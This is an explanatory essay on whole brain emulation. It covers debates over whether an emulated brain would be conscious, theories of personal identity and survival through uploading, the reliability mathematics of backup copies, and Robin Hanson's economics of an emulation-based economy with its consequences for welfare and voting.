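Some think biology matters because of what it enables the brain to do. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, call this Type B biological naturalism. On this view, living tissue processes information in ways that other materials can't. For example, voltages in a neuron vary continuously, while a computer rounds every number, and in a chaotic system small rounding errors soon grow large. Klatzmann and Doerig note that the weather is also continuous and chaotic. Computers can't predict the exact weather a month ahead, but they reproduce how storms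 form and move. A Type B naturalist would have to show that a brain model of similar accuracy still left out something that consciousness needs.

In the Type A version, living matter is essential even if a machine could process exactly the same information, so adding detail to the model can't help. The molecules in an emulated cell are numbers, and a power station supplies the energy that keeps them in order. If the power fails, the emulated cell pauses rather than starves, and it can resume when the power returns. Seth leans towards the view that the living material itself matters. He thinks a simulation of the brain's biology would be guaranteed to produce experience only if computation is sufficient for experience, which he doubts.

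Even so, few of these writers think carbon is necessary. Seth allows that other materials might support life. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) makes self-production the criterion. A system made of any substance could in principle meet it, but the system would have to make its own components from raw matter. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) requires only that a system be able to form a self-maintaining "informational individual".

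A data centre whose robots mined ore, made chips and replaced every part that wore out might well pass the strict test. But only the complex as a whole would maintain itself, and each emulation would be one of the many programs it ran. To pass individually, an emulation would need a body that built and repaired itself. That would make it an artificial organism, which nobody could copy by copying a file.

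The best reply to biological naturalism is that consciousness may have arisen in living things on Earth without requiring life. Liver cells metabolise, repair themselves and maintain voltages across their membranes, yet nobody thinks livers are conscious. Something else must distinguish brains from livers, and the obvious candidate is the way brain cells signal to one another, which an emulation copies. Consciousness might still require both signalling and life. Ordinary observation can't show whether signalling alone is enough, because all the conscious beings we know of are alive.

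Self-production also seems too slow to account for changes in experience. Experience changes within a fraction of a second, while most proteins in the brain last for days. Drugs that block most protein production in an animal's brain for several hours interfere with lasting memories, but the animal stays awake. This counts against any view that each moment of experience depends on the cell rebuilding itself at that moment. It counts less against Lane's view, since membrane voltages change quickly and a brain without oxygen loses consciousness in seconds.

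### Belrose's argument from copying

*AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) gives a different reason to exclude software. Taylor Belrose, a former AI interpretability researcher, accepts that AI may become intelligent enough to wipe out humanity and spread across galaxies, but argues that it could never be conscious because software can be copied, reset and repeated endlessly. An organism has a single life in which it keeps learning and forgetting, and nothing can pause it or restore it from a backup. Belrose thinks this one-way passage through time is the essence of life and consciousness.

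The argument would exclude every emulation on an ordinary computer. To test it, suppose doctors had a machine that could halt every molecule in a woman's body and restart them a year later. She would notice only that the date had jumped. Now suppose the machine could also record her body exactly and restore it to an earlier state. On Friday evening it restores her body to its state on Monday morning, and she lives through the week again with no memory of the first time. In both weeks she tastes her coffee and worries about her work. The reset erases her memories of the first week, but it doesn't mean that nobody had those experiences.

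If engineers built the machine but never switched it on, a rule that excluded anyone who *could* be reset would still imply that she stopped being conscious when they finished it, although nothing about her had changed.

Belrose could answer that no such machine is possible, because living bodies are irreversible by nature. That may be true, but then irreversibility has to explain consciousness, and the burning of a log is irreversible too. Medicine also has milder versions of the machine. In some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, halt the circulation for up to half an hour, and then rewarm the patient. Some sedatives leave people able to talk during a procedure they will never remember. Neither practice makes anyone doubt that these patients are conscious before and after, or that the sedated ones are conscious while they talk.

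Copying seems no more of a problem than pausing. In an essay, the Soliton Group imagines millions of copies of one brain, each woken for a single conversation and then destroyed. Each copy would presumably have its own brief experience. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) assumes that conscious AI people could have yearly backups and argues that this would transform the significance of identity and death. These cases raise serious difficulties about which person survives and how to count people, but only if the copies are conscious.

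Belrose also makes two points that don't rely on the reset button. One is that a program completely controls what an AI does. An emulation's program, though, would consist of general rules for neurons and a record of one person's synapses, and no programmer would have chosen that person's wishes or opinions. If the problem is that a program can be replayed exactly, engineers could feed it random electrical noise from its hardware so that no two runs were alike, but it would be very odd if that made an unconscious machine conscious.

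Belrose also thinks that real consciousness has to grow by itself and can't be made in a factory, much as a perfect counterfeit banknote is still counterfeit because of where it came from. This rule is hard to apply to emulations, because factories would make the computers but the pattern they ran would have grown over decades in a living brain.

### What experts think

No survey seems to have asked a large group of experts the exact question, whether a faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Several have asked about machines more generally:

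- In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of academic philosophers, which had 1,785 respondents, about 39 per cent of those who answered the question accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious. About 3 per cent said this of the AI systems of the time. Roughly a third favoured functionalism as a theory of consciousness, which made it the most popular option but not a majority view.
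- Jolien Francken and colleagues surveyed 166 consciousness researchers around two conferences in 2018 and 2019. About two-thirds thought that machines definitely or probably could be conscious.
- Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 65 per cent chance that somebody will create one by 2100.

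The last group is the smallest and the most optimistic, probably because people who study digital minds tend to believe they are possible. Its 90 per cent figure also covers every kind of computer. In the questionnaire, *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios Jan 2025* (2025), respondents were told to count a brain emulation that could experience the same things as a biological human, which settles the point in dispute here by definition. But philosophers who doubt that AI will be conscious may have been thinking of chatbots, and some of them might be more confident about a copied brain.

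Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* linked the neuroscientists' median estimate of about 40 per cent for emulating a preserved brain to the prospect of uploading one's consciousness. That estimate concerned memory behaviour and did not address whether an emulation would feel anything.

### Whether experiments could decide between the theories

Experiments on consciousness usually compare cases in which people report an experience with cases in which they don't. Klatzmann and Doerig describe a blind patient who reported simple visual experiences when researchers stimulated the visual part of the brain through implanted electrodes. The researchers believed the patient, as almost anyone would. If living matter were essential in itself, one could always suspect that the implant had produced the report without the experience, however good implants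 became. No result could confirm or remove that suspicion, and the gradual-replacement argument has the same limit.

Type B naturalism makes testable predictions. A brain emulation should go wrong somewhere if living tissue has abilities that consciousness needs and no computer can match. If an emulation learned, slept and talked about its feelings for years much as the original person would have, that would be strong evidence against the view, provided nobody had trained it to sound human. It would not be evidence for or against integrated information theory, which allows a computer to do all this without being conscious.

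Integrated information theory is easier to test in people. It predicts that neurons that are silent but able to fire can contribute to an experience. Most rival theories connect experience to neural activity, so they don't predict this. Albantakis says researchers are already testing the prediction. Lane's proposal is testable too, because he thinks anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria. If an anaesthetic removed consciousness that way while leaving the signals between neurons almost untouched, functionalists would find that difficult to explain.

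Results like these would show which features matter in a human brain. Applying them to a computer would require assuming that the same features matter everywhere, and a computer's own reports couldn't settle whether they do. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, considers the direct question of whether AI can be conscious intractable at present, partly because there is no accepted scientific theory of consciousness. Emulations would have one advantage over other AI systems, because researchers could compare an emulation with the brain it came from, part by part, and know exactly which physical features it lacked, even if they still disagreed about whether those features mattered.

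## Whether an uploaded person would survive, and for how long

A conscious emulation would make the scanned person immortal only if it were the same person and could last. Emulations could outnumber all other minds even if every original died during the scan and every emulation were a new individual with a dead person's memories, but scanning would not then have extended the originals' lives, as some of them had hoped.

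### Three kinds of transfer

Every known way to scan a brain in enough detail for emulation destroys it. Chalmers calls this destructive uploading and compares it with two alternatives that nobody can yet attempt. A nondestructive scan would leave the original person alive, alongside an emulation with the same memories. In gradual uploading, tiny machines would replace the neurons one at a time and perhaps send their computations to a computer by radio.

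Even if emulations would be conscious, the person scanned might not survive. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin's experiences would be just like his, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. In the same way, an emulation might be exactly like the person scanned without being that person.

### Theories of personal identity

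Philosophers disagree about what makes someone today the same person as someone who existed years ago. On the psychological view, they are the same person if today's memories, beliefs and character developed out of the earlier ones through a chain of mental causes. On the biological view, a person is a living organism, or perhaps its brain, and lasts exactly as long as that does. On the closest-continuer view, a person continues as the later being with the strongest connection to them, provided it is strong enough. After a nondestructive scan, that is the person with the old body, but after a destructive one the emulation is the best remaining candidate.

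The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people should care about having successors with the right psychological connection to them, whether or not any successor is strictly the same person. Suppose surgeons move the two halves of a man's brain into two new bodies, and each half is enough to keep his memories and character. He can't be identical to both of the people who wake up, because they are two people. Some supporters of the psychological view therefore add the condition that a person survives only if there is a single successor. But if one of the transplants had failed, they would say the man had survived as the person with the other half, and it would be strange if a second success were as bad for him as death.

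*Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, an essay on the Carboncopies website, defends a bolder view called branching identity. On this view, the stream of consciousness divides, and both successors continue the person. People often assume instead that the old stream stays in the old brain while a new one starts in the computer. The branching view has much the same practical implications as Parfit's, but its defenders have to explain how two people who differ from each other can both be the same earlier person, a problem Parfit's view avoids.

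If emulations are conscious, the views have these consequences:

| View | Destructive scan | Scan that spares the original | Gradual replacement | Two copies after a destructive scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Dies | Survives in the old body | Probably dies | Dies |
| Psychological, with a ban on branching | Survives | Dies | Survives | Dies |
| Closest-continuer | Survives | Survives in the old body | Survives | Dies if the copies tie |
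| Parfit's | Keeps what matters | Keeps it in both | Keeps what matters | Keeps it in both |
| Branching | Survives | Survives as both | Survives | Survives as both |

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 54 per cent of about 1,000 philosophers thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27 per cent thought it would be survival. Some of those who said death probably doubted that the emulation would be conscious. Opinion was more evenly split on a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate from new atoms, with 40 per cent saying death and 35 per cent survival. People's answers largely follow from their theories of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey, 67 per cent of those who held the psychological view called teletransportation survival, compared with 12 per cent of those who held the biological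 view.

### Arguments against survival and for it

Suppose engineers upload a man called Dave without harming him. Chalmers calls the man with the old body BioDave and the emulation DigiDave, and gives the pessimist this argument:

1. After a nondestructive upload, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave after a destructive upload either.
3. So Dave does not survive a destructive upload.

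BioDave seems to have the better claim to Dave's house and friends, which supports the first premise. The second is plausible because killing BioDave does nothing to DigiDave, so it is hard to see how it could turn DigiDave into Dave. Closest-continuer theorists say it does, so they must accept that Dave's survival depends on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers thinks optimists do better to treat the case as a division, as Parfit would. On that view, Dave survives as both in the sense that matters, although it remains unclear which of them would own his house.

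The optimist's argument starts from gradual replacement. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with an artificial equivalent every month for 100 months.

1. Dave survives each replacement, so he survives all 100.
2. If Dave would survive gradual replacement, he would survive instant replacement.
3. So Dave would survive an instant destructive upload.

Anyone who rejects the first premise must say that replacing some small part of a brain can kill a person, or that Dave dies gradually. Either answer raises the worry that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains is killing us too. To support the second premise, Chalmers speeds the process up from months to hours, minutes and seconds, and finds no speed at which Dave clearly stops surviving. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that survival depends on the intermediate stages, when the brain is partly replaced, and an instant upload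 has none. He leans towards optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He is confident only that gradual uploading is the safest kind.

### Two copies started at once

Because a person's scan is a file, engineers could start two emulations from it at the same moment. Olson considers this case in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*. Both emulations would have exactly the same connection to the original person, so if either were that person, both would be. That is impossible because they would be two people, so neither would be the original.

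This case damages the optimist's argument that Dave survives as DigiDave, because the same reasoning would show that he also survives as a second DigiDave, which would make two people one. The argument can still support Parfit's weaker claim that each copy has what matters in survival. The case also shows a difference between gradual and instant uploading, since replacing one brain bit by bit normally produces one successor, while a scan can produce any number.

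The pessimist's argument is not much stronger. Its first premise is convincing because BioDave has Dave's body and so has a stronger claim to be Dave than DigiDave does. But if a destructive scan produces two emulations, nobody has a stronger claim than they do. A pessimist therefore needs a separate reason to think that no emulation could be Dave. Olson's reason is that people are material things, and a material thing, such as a dog, can't be sent by telegraph because it can't move from one place to another unless some of its matter does.

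The ban on branching avoids the contradiction, but Olson finds it arbitrary. Starting the second computer has no effect on the first, yet it would decide whether Dave had survived. Under the ban, even a scan that did Dave no harm would be fatal, because it would leave two people with his psychology. If Martians secretly copied a woman's brain while she was talking, she would cease to exist mid-sentence and nobody would notice. If someone stored Dave's scan and started a second copy 50 years after the first, a defender of the ban would have to say either that Dave died at that moment or that he had never survived.

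Some enthusiasts say that a person is a pattern of information, so both computers hold the same person. Goldwater's *Uploads, Faxes, and You* argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have as many instances as a book has copies. But a pattern can't change, so it can't wake up or change its mind. If someone moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs change position, but the two shapes stay as they were. The copies would also soon have different thoughts. For counting minds, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* gives a more useful answer, which is that two running copies are two instances of the process, just as two similar brains are not one person.

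Olson thinks the best defence of uploading treats people as stretched out in time, like railway lines. Two lines can share a track before they separate, and on this view two people shared Dave's body until the scan. The view is consistent, but it means that the number of people in Dave's chair before the scan depends on how many copies somebody starts later.

He then asks whether the copies would matter to the original as his own future does. He imagines that kidnappers will scan him without harming him, and then torture either him or the emulation. If uploading preserved what matters, he should have no preference, but he would much rather they tortured the emulation. He admits that this reaction might be mistaken. It may also depend on the original still being there. If the scan were destructive and the kidnappers planned to torture both resulting copies, few people facing the scan would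 feel that the torture didn't concern them.

Parfit's view allows uploading to work, but it may weaken the reason for wanting it. According to *The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism*, people want to live on as emulations because they think of identity as a deep fact beyond their mental and physical characteristics. But the case for uploading assumes that there is no such fact and that identity is only a matter of patterns. Wang (2026) reaches a related conclusion from mortal computation, the idea that a mind is tied to the particular tissue that runs it. Wang concludes that if the upload is conscious, the consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". People who are afraid of dying have more reason to mind this than people who mainly want their work finished or their children looked after.

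### Whether gradual replacement is different

Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it is inconsistent to trust gradual replacement but fear scan-and-copy. They imagine a series of replacements, each slightly faster than the last, ranging from 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days for the whole brain, to every neuron at once. Any speed chosen as the limit for survival would be arbitrary, so they conclude that people would survive either both methods or neither.

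The philosopher Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A car that gets new parts over the years is still the same car, but if a garage scraps every part overnight and assembles an identical car from new ones, the owner has a different car. Weber's explanation is that a thing persists by causing its own later states. In gradual replacement, the existing parts help determine what the whole does next, whereas in sudden replacement almost everything about the new object comes from outside it. This is a good reason to treat the two methods differently, although it leaves borderline cases at the speeds in between.

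On Weber's view, a person could survive a gradual upload but could not then rely on backups, the usual protection for software, to become immortal. If a fire destroyed the computer and engineers restored a backup elsewhere, this would amount to scan-and-copy uploading, so on Weber's view the person would die in the fire and the restored emulation would be a replica. Survival through backups is therefore possible only if the psychological view or something like Parfit's is correct.

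People who have their brains preserved today can't choose gradual replacement. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports a survey of about 20 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival. On average, they gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. The figure was 53 per cent for repair by molecular machines and 23 per cent for more conventional repair of cells. These are enthusiasts' estimates, and they don't account for whether the organisations storing the brains would last. Chalmers says that restarting the preserved brain itself would be like waking someone from a long coma. If engineers only made an emulation from it, all the doubts about destructive uploading would apply.

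### How long two copies would last

Software doesn't age, but the machines that hold it fail. The simplest protection is a backup file that engineers store in another place and update regularly. A second emulation running independently would have its own experiences and become a different person, so it wouldn't serve as a backup.

Engineers estimate how long a pair of copies will last with a standard model of disk failure. Suppose accidents destroy each copy at random at an average rate λ, and engineers rebuild a lost copy from the other at an average rate μ. Let T₂ be the average time until both copies are gone, starting with two, and T₁ the average time starting with one:

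T₂ = 1/(2λ) + T₁

T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + [μ/(λ + μ)] T₂

With two copies, the first loss comes after 1/(2λ) on average, since either copy could fail. With one copy left, the next event is either a rebuild or the final loss. It comes after 1/(λ + μ) on average, and the chance that it is a rebuild is μ/(λ + μ). A rebuild returns the system to two copies, which is why T₂ appears again. Substituting the second equation into the first gives:

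T₂ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²)

If each copy is lost once a century on average and takes a month to rebuild, λ is 0.01 a year, μ is 12 a year, and the average time until both copies are lost is about 60,000 years. A month is realistic, since copying 3 petabytes in that time takes a connection of about 9 gigabits a second. Most of the benefit comes from rebuilding, since two copies without it (μ = 0) would last only 150 years on average, compared with 100 years for one. A third copy, also rebuilt after each loss, would raise the average to tens of millions of years.

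Even with an average survival time of 60,000 years, the chance of losing both copies in the first thousand years is about 1.7 per cent. Greenan, Plank and Wylie argue in *Mean time to meaningless* that engineers misuse this model when they quote lifetimes of centuries or millennia, such as 1,400 years for one archive. In the model, a machine is no more likely to fail when it is old than when it is new, but real disks wear out and their failures tend to cluster. The formula is useful for comparing one copy with two, but 60,000 years is not a reliable forecast.

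### A chance of surviving for ever

If an uploaded person has a fixed number of copies, all of them will eventually be lost, even if the chance of that happening in any one year is extremely small. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) showed that the number of copies has to grow, but that very slow growth is enough.

Let p be the chance that a copy is lost in a given year, and N(t) the number of copies in year t. If copies fail independently and engineers replace the losses each year, the chance of losing them all in year t is p^N(t). The chance of surviving for ever is the product of the chances of surviving each year:

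P = (1 − p^N(1)) × (1 − p^N(2)) × (1 − p^N(3)) × …

This product stays above zero if the yearly chances of total loss add up to a finite number. If N(t) grows as the logarithm of t to base *a*, the chance of total loss in year t is t raised to the power log_a(p). When *a* is between 1 and 1/p, that power is below −1, so the sum is finite. When *a* is 1/p or more, the copies multiply too slowly and eventual loss is certain.

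For example, let p be 1 per cent. The owner keeps two copies for the first nine years, three from year 10, four from year 100, and one more each time the emulation's age grows tenfold. The chance of total loss is 1 in 10,000 in each of the first nine years, 1 in a million in each of the next 90, and so on. Over all time, these chances add up to 1 in 1,000, so the emulation has about a 99.9 per cent chance of never being lost. It would need only eight copies after a million years and eleven after a billion.

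The paper also gives a formula for how fast to make copies, but it mistakenly uses the share of copies destroyed instead of the share that survives. At a loss of 1 per cent a year, the formula gives a yearly growth factor of about 100, when about 1.01 is enough to replace the losses. The main result doesn't depend on this formula.

### What could destroy every copy

Both calculations assume that the copies fail independently. If some event destroyed all the copies once every thousand years on average, the average lifetime of the pair would fall from 60,000 years to slightly less than 1,000. Adding more copies exposed to the same event would not raise it above 1,000.

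Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, calculated how much such assumptions matter for data on a pair of disks. If nobody checks the disks for silent errors, the data last 32 years on average. With three checks a year, the average rises to 6,129 years, but it drops to 613 if one failure makes another ten times as likely. The factor of ten is a guess, and the researchers think the true effect could be thousands of times larger.

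Keeping copies far apart helps, but not always enough. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, a backup centre across the river took over as planned, but staff couldn't reach it in the chaos and it eventually stopped working too. An administrator who controls every copy can also delete them all by mistake, and an attacker or an angry employee can do it on purpose. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* raises the question of how serious a crime it would be to delete a person's backup if they never needed it. Some emulations might delete themselves. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 45 per cent said they would choose immortality and 41 per cent said they wouldn't.

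A file can also survive without being usable. An emulation needs software that can interpret its 3 petabytes and a machine that can run that software. If the format becomes obsolete or someone loses the encryption key, every copy becomes useless at the same time. The keepers of a running emulation would notice such problems whenever they moved it to new hardware, but a paused one could become unreadable decades before anybody tried to start it.

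Baker and colleagues think money is the biggest threat. They describe a customer who lost all the photographs she had stored with an online service because she hadn't bought anything within the required period. The company had sent its warnings to an old email address. An emulation would need somebody to pay for electricity, repairs and new machines for as long as it existed. Chalmers considers leaving money in a bank account with compound interest to pay for a future reconstruction, but doubts that today's financial system will still matter by then.

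Sandberg and Armstrong accept that in practice the main dangers will be those common to all copies. They suggest managing the copies with several independent systems, so that one faulty system can't ruin every copy. Physics sets a final limit, because the matter that stores the information may eventually break down. *AGI and lock in* is more optimistic about the other dangers, arguing that institutions run by artificial general intelligence could preserve and pursue a set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such institutions could presumably maintain emulations too, if their values included doing so.

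These dangers matter much less for a count of minds in 2100, because an emulation that started in 2070 would need to last only 30 years. Even if a disaster destroyed all its copies once in a thousand years on average, the chance of losing it by 2100 would be about 3 per cent.

### Old backups and gradual change

Survival by backup is a matter of degree. A restored person loses everything since the last backup, so the loss depends on how often the person is backed up. *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* describes Shriya, an AI person who backs herself up once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident in August, and her friends restore her from a copy made in March. The new Shriya feels as if she had fallen asleep in March. She has to repeat her knitting course and may not want to keep a promise she made in July. Losing five months is a bit like amnesia. If her last backup came from the age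 of five, her friends would get a child who might grow up to be someone quite different, and most people would call that a death.

Ordinary change could have the same effect without any accident. Suppose an emulation kept 99 per cent of its memories and traits each year and replaced the rest. After a century, 37 per cent of the originals would remain, and after 500 years less than 1 per cent. Chalmers thinks a person can survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happens gradually, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. He may be right, but the surviving person might have almost nothing in common with the one who wanted to live for ever. Resetting the emulation to an early backup every few decades would preserve its character, but it would lose everything it had learned since the backup was made.

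Backups do not protect against a flaw in the emulation itself. If its rules for learning are slightly wrong, every copy will go wrong in the same way when it runs. Engineers could restore a version from before the damage appeared, but it would deteriorate again unless they had corrected the fault.

### Whether a stored file is alive

Storing an emulation is far cheaper than running one. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing 3 petabytes costs $60,000 a month, about as much as running the emulation for an hour and a half at $40,000 an hour. Two stored copies would cost $1.44 million a year. An investment fund that earned 2 per cent a year after inflation would need $72 million to pay that bill indefinitely. Most people couldn't afford this today, but $72 million is about a fifth of the cost of running one emulation for a year.

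On the theories of consciousness considered here that connect experience to activity, a stored file has no experiences, because nothing in it changes and no part of it affects any other. But the person isn't clearly dead. If somebody can restart a paused emulation and eventually does, it is in much the same position as a surgical patient whose brain is cooled until its activity stops.

The length of a pause makes no difference to the emulation, but it matters for claims about long life. If an emulation spends 999 years in storage and one year running, the person has lived only one more year. If nobody ever restarts it, the person has lived no longer than if they had died when it was paused.

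## How emulations could multiply

Running one emulation would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year at current prices, so emulations will stay rare unless somebody gains by paying for them. The economist Robin Hanson thinks employers would gain. He made the argument in the essay *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and developed it in the book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" is short for "emulation".

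### When a copy pays for itself

Raising and training a human lawyer takes about 25 years. Once one emulation has learned contract law, a copy of it needs only a computer and can start work the same day. Hanson imagines an emulated lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. She might agree to be copied as long as the copy would find its life worth living. The copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

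Hanson's reasoning amounts to a simple condition. A copy covers its costs if

h × w(N) > c + m

Here *w(N)* is the hourly wage when *N* copies do the work, and *h* is the share of its time that each copy spends working. Running a copy for an hour costs *c*, and *m* is the least it will accept per hour on top of that, including any loan repayments. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers *w*, so copying continues until *h* × *w(N)* falls to *c* + *m*.

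Suppose the lawyer's copies cost $20 an hour to run, want another $10 an hour, and work 12 hours in every 24. They need to charge at least $60 per hour of work to cover the hours they don't work. If human lawyers charge $200, copying is very profitable, and the fee falls towards $60 as the copies multiply. If a second lawyer's copies want only $2 an hour beyond their running cost, they can charge as little as $44 and take over the market.

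Hanson expects almost all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He thinks this would happen by the time engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds.

Rest is expensive in such an economy because the chips cost much the same whether the emulation is working or asleep. Hanson therefore expects "spurs" to do most of the work. A spur is a copy that begins fresh at the start of a working day, does a task, and then ends or retires. It works for nearly all of its short existence, so *h* is close to one. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

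Emulations are so numerous in Hanson's scenario because most are spurs, copies that last only a few hours. This is a problem for the claim that most minds could be immortal emulations by 2100. Hanson thinks emulations would regard the end of a spur as forgetting part of their own lives rather than as a death. If he is right, spurs are not separate immortal minds either, and counting each one would exaggerate the population.

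### How far the cost has to fall

An emulation would cost $40,000 an hour by the earlier estimate, while a skilled professional costs about $200. To compete, emulations would have to become 200 times cheaper, which takes between seven and eight halvings of their cost. Because the number of chips an emulation needs is uncertain, the required fall could be anywhere from 100-fold to 400-fold. If an emulation worked only half the time, its cost would have to halve once more.

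If the same 20,000 chips could run an emulation at five times real time, an hour of its thinking would cost only $8,000, which would then have to fall 40-fold to match the professional's fee. But cheaper chips alone wouldn't be enough, because the electricity for running in real time costs about $2,800 an hour, 14 times that fee.

If the price of computing keeps falling tenfold every 6.4 years, a 200-fold fall takes about 15 years. By 2060 the same trend would cut the cost of an emulation to about 20 cents an hour. Reaching that price requires energy efficiency to improve at least 14,000-fold, which physics seems to allow but is not guaranteed. If it happened, a team that finished the first human emulation in 2060 could undercut human professionals immediately. The cost of hardware is therefore a serious obstacle to an emulation economy in the 2030s, but it may be a minor one by the time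 anybody knows how to build an emulation.

### Selection for people willing to be copied

Hanson argues that a few people willing to work for little more than the cost of staying alive could fill every vacancy with copies of themselves, even though most people would refuse. The values of those few would soon dominate. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who are unusually willing to live hard lives, since they are the most likely to repay.

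Hanson expects that, over many rounds of copying, selection would favour lineages that earn the best long-term return on what they invest in copies, skills and leisure. People who dislike copying themselves would become a small minority. Those who copied themselves for the pleasure of company would multiply at first and then run out of money. Selection would also favour people who don't much mind whether a particular copy survives.

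*The Age of Em* predicts that most wages would go to copies of about 1,000 people, who would be roughly as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. These copies would work perhaps 12 hours a day, and most would have a subjective age of 50 or more. In the 1994 essay, Hanson considered an even narrower outcome, in which billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned could fill almost all the jobs if scanning a brain were far more expensive than copying a file. In either case, emulations could outnumber everyone else even if almost nobody alive today had been uploaded.

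Hanson says that these workers need not suffer, because poverty in virtual reality involves no hunger, illness or physical exhaustion, and that nearly all humans before the last few centuries lived near subsistence. According to a critique published by Econlib (2016), this history is no comfort, because a middle-class parent would not feel better about a child's future poverty on hearing that most animals had lived the same way.

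Hanson thinks even the longer-lived emulations would have limited careers, because minds become inflexible with experience and after one or a few subjective centuries could no longer compete with younger ones. They would then retire to a very slow speed. He expects this to be cheap because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, down to a millionth of real time. At today's prices, however, slowing an emulation below about a five-hundredth of real time would save very little, because storing its data would still cost about $80 an hour.

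### An economy that doubles every month

A modern economy can build machines much faster than it can raise people to use them. In Hanson's scenario, factories make the workers too, so a shortage of labour never holds back growth. He predicts that the economy would double every few weeks. Economic Rockstar's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* compares this with a present doubling time of about 15 years. If the economy doubled every month, it would become about 17 million times larger in two years. The same growth would take 360 years at today's pace.

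He bases the number on how long today's factories take to produce their own weight in goods, and on the history of economic growth. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies grew faster still. Extending the pattern gives a doubling time of less than a month for the next era.

Another critique (Econlib, 2016) was that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which Hanson doesn't have. The historical argument rests on little evidence, because it predicts a third change in the pace of growth from only two earlier ones. The argument about factories is better, but a factory that makes its own weight in goods hasn't made a second factory. An emulation economy would also have to duplicate its mines, power stations and chip plants, and a chip plant now takes years to build. Growth could be many times faster than today's and still fall far short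 of monthly doubling.

For a forecast about 2100, how fast emulations multiply may matter less than how long their era lasts. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Hanson said the era might be over in a year or two and that he didn't know what would follow. Typical emulations would run at 1,000 times human speed, so the era would feel like a thousand years or more to them. But on that timeline, if emulations took over the economy in 2070, the era would end by about 2072. Hanson's theory would then be almost no help in predicting who was in the majority in 2100.

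### Humans without wages

Biological humans couldn't compete for work in this economy. Hanson compared them to horses after cars arrived, and said they would all have to retire. But he expects them to be rich as a group, because they would start with nearly all the land, buildings and company shares, which would rise in value as the economy grew. Humans' total wealth would increase even as their share of the world's wealth shrank.

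People's wealth then depends on whether they own assets. If a woman has $50,000 in shares and their value doubles every two months, she has $3.2 million after a year. Her neighbour, who rented a flat and lived on a salary, has lost the salary and gained nothing from the growth. Hanson recommends that people prepare by diversifying their savings or buying insurance, and in 1994 he suggested letting them exchange part of their future wages for shares in a fund. He admitted that many people might fail to diversify and later ask politicians to rescue them.

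In that case, he would prefer that governments tax emulations and their copies rather than ban them, and give the money to those who had lost out. He points out that, counted per head, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

### Voting, welfare and property

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines what happens when a population like this has rights. It covers digital minds of every kind, which can multiply as fast as factories build computers for them, provided their work pays for the hardware. Population changes that would take humans centuries could therefore happen within a small part of one lifetime. A new digital mind is also an adult from the start, whereas human reproduction takes nine months and produces a baby.

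Suppose a country pays each of its 50 million adults a basic income of $12,000 a year, or $600 billion in total. It gives a million emulations the same rights, and their number doubles every year. They become a majority of the electorate during the sixth year. After ten years there are about a billion of them, and dividing the same budget equally among humans and emulations gives each about $560 a year. An emulation might live on that if computing had become cheap enough, but a human couldn't.

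The emulations' output could increase the budget. But wages close to running cost leave little to tax, so most of the extra money would have to come from the owners of capital, many of them human. Shulman and Bostrom point out that sharing the money according to need would leave humans worse off, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. The digital majority would also control the rules on property, and therefore what happens to the shares and land that Hanson's retired humans live on.

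Hanson answers that groups able to seize everyone else's wealth rarely do. For example, short people could kill all the tall ones, but they have tall friends and would worry about which group came next. He concludes that the safest policy is to let emulations live, work and trade alongside humans, and that segregating them or treating them as property would be dangerous. This is sensible advice about violence, but it offers less protection against a majority voting to raise taxes on a minority, as majorities already do.

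Shulman and Bostrom propose changing the rules, and they ask whether humans would accept the same rules if they could multiply as easily. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would surely limit how many they made. They might require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child, or allocate permits by quota. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make each person share one vote with all their copies. By that test, similar limits on emulations need not be discriminatory. The test matters more for emulations than for other digital minds, because a copied human mind lacks the differences that might justify treating an alien mind differently.

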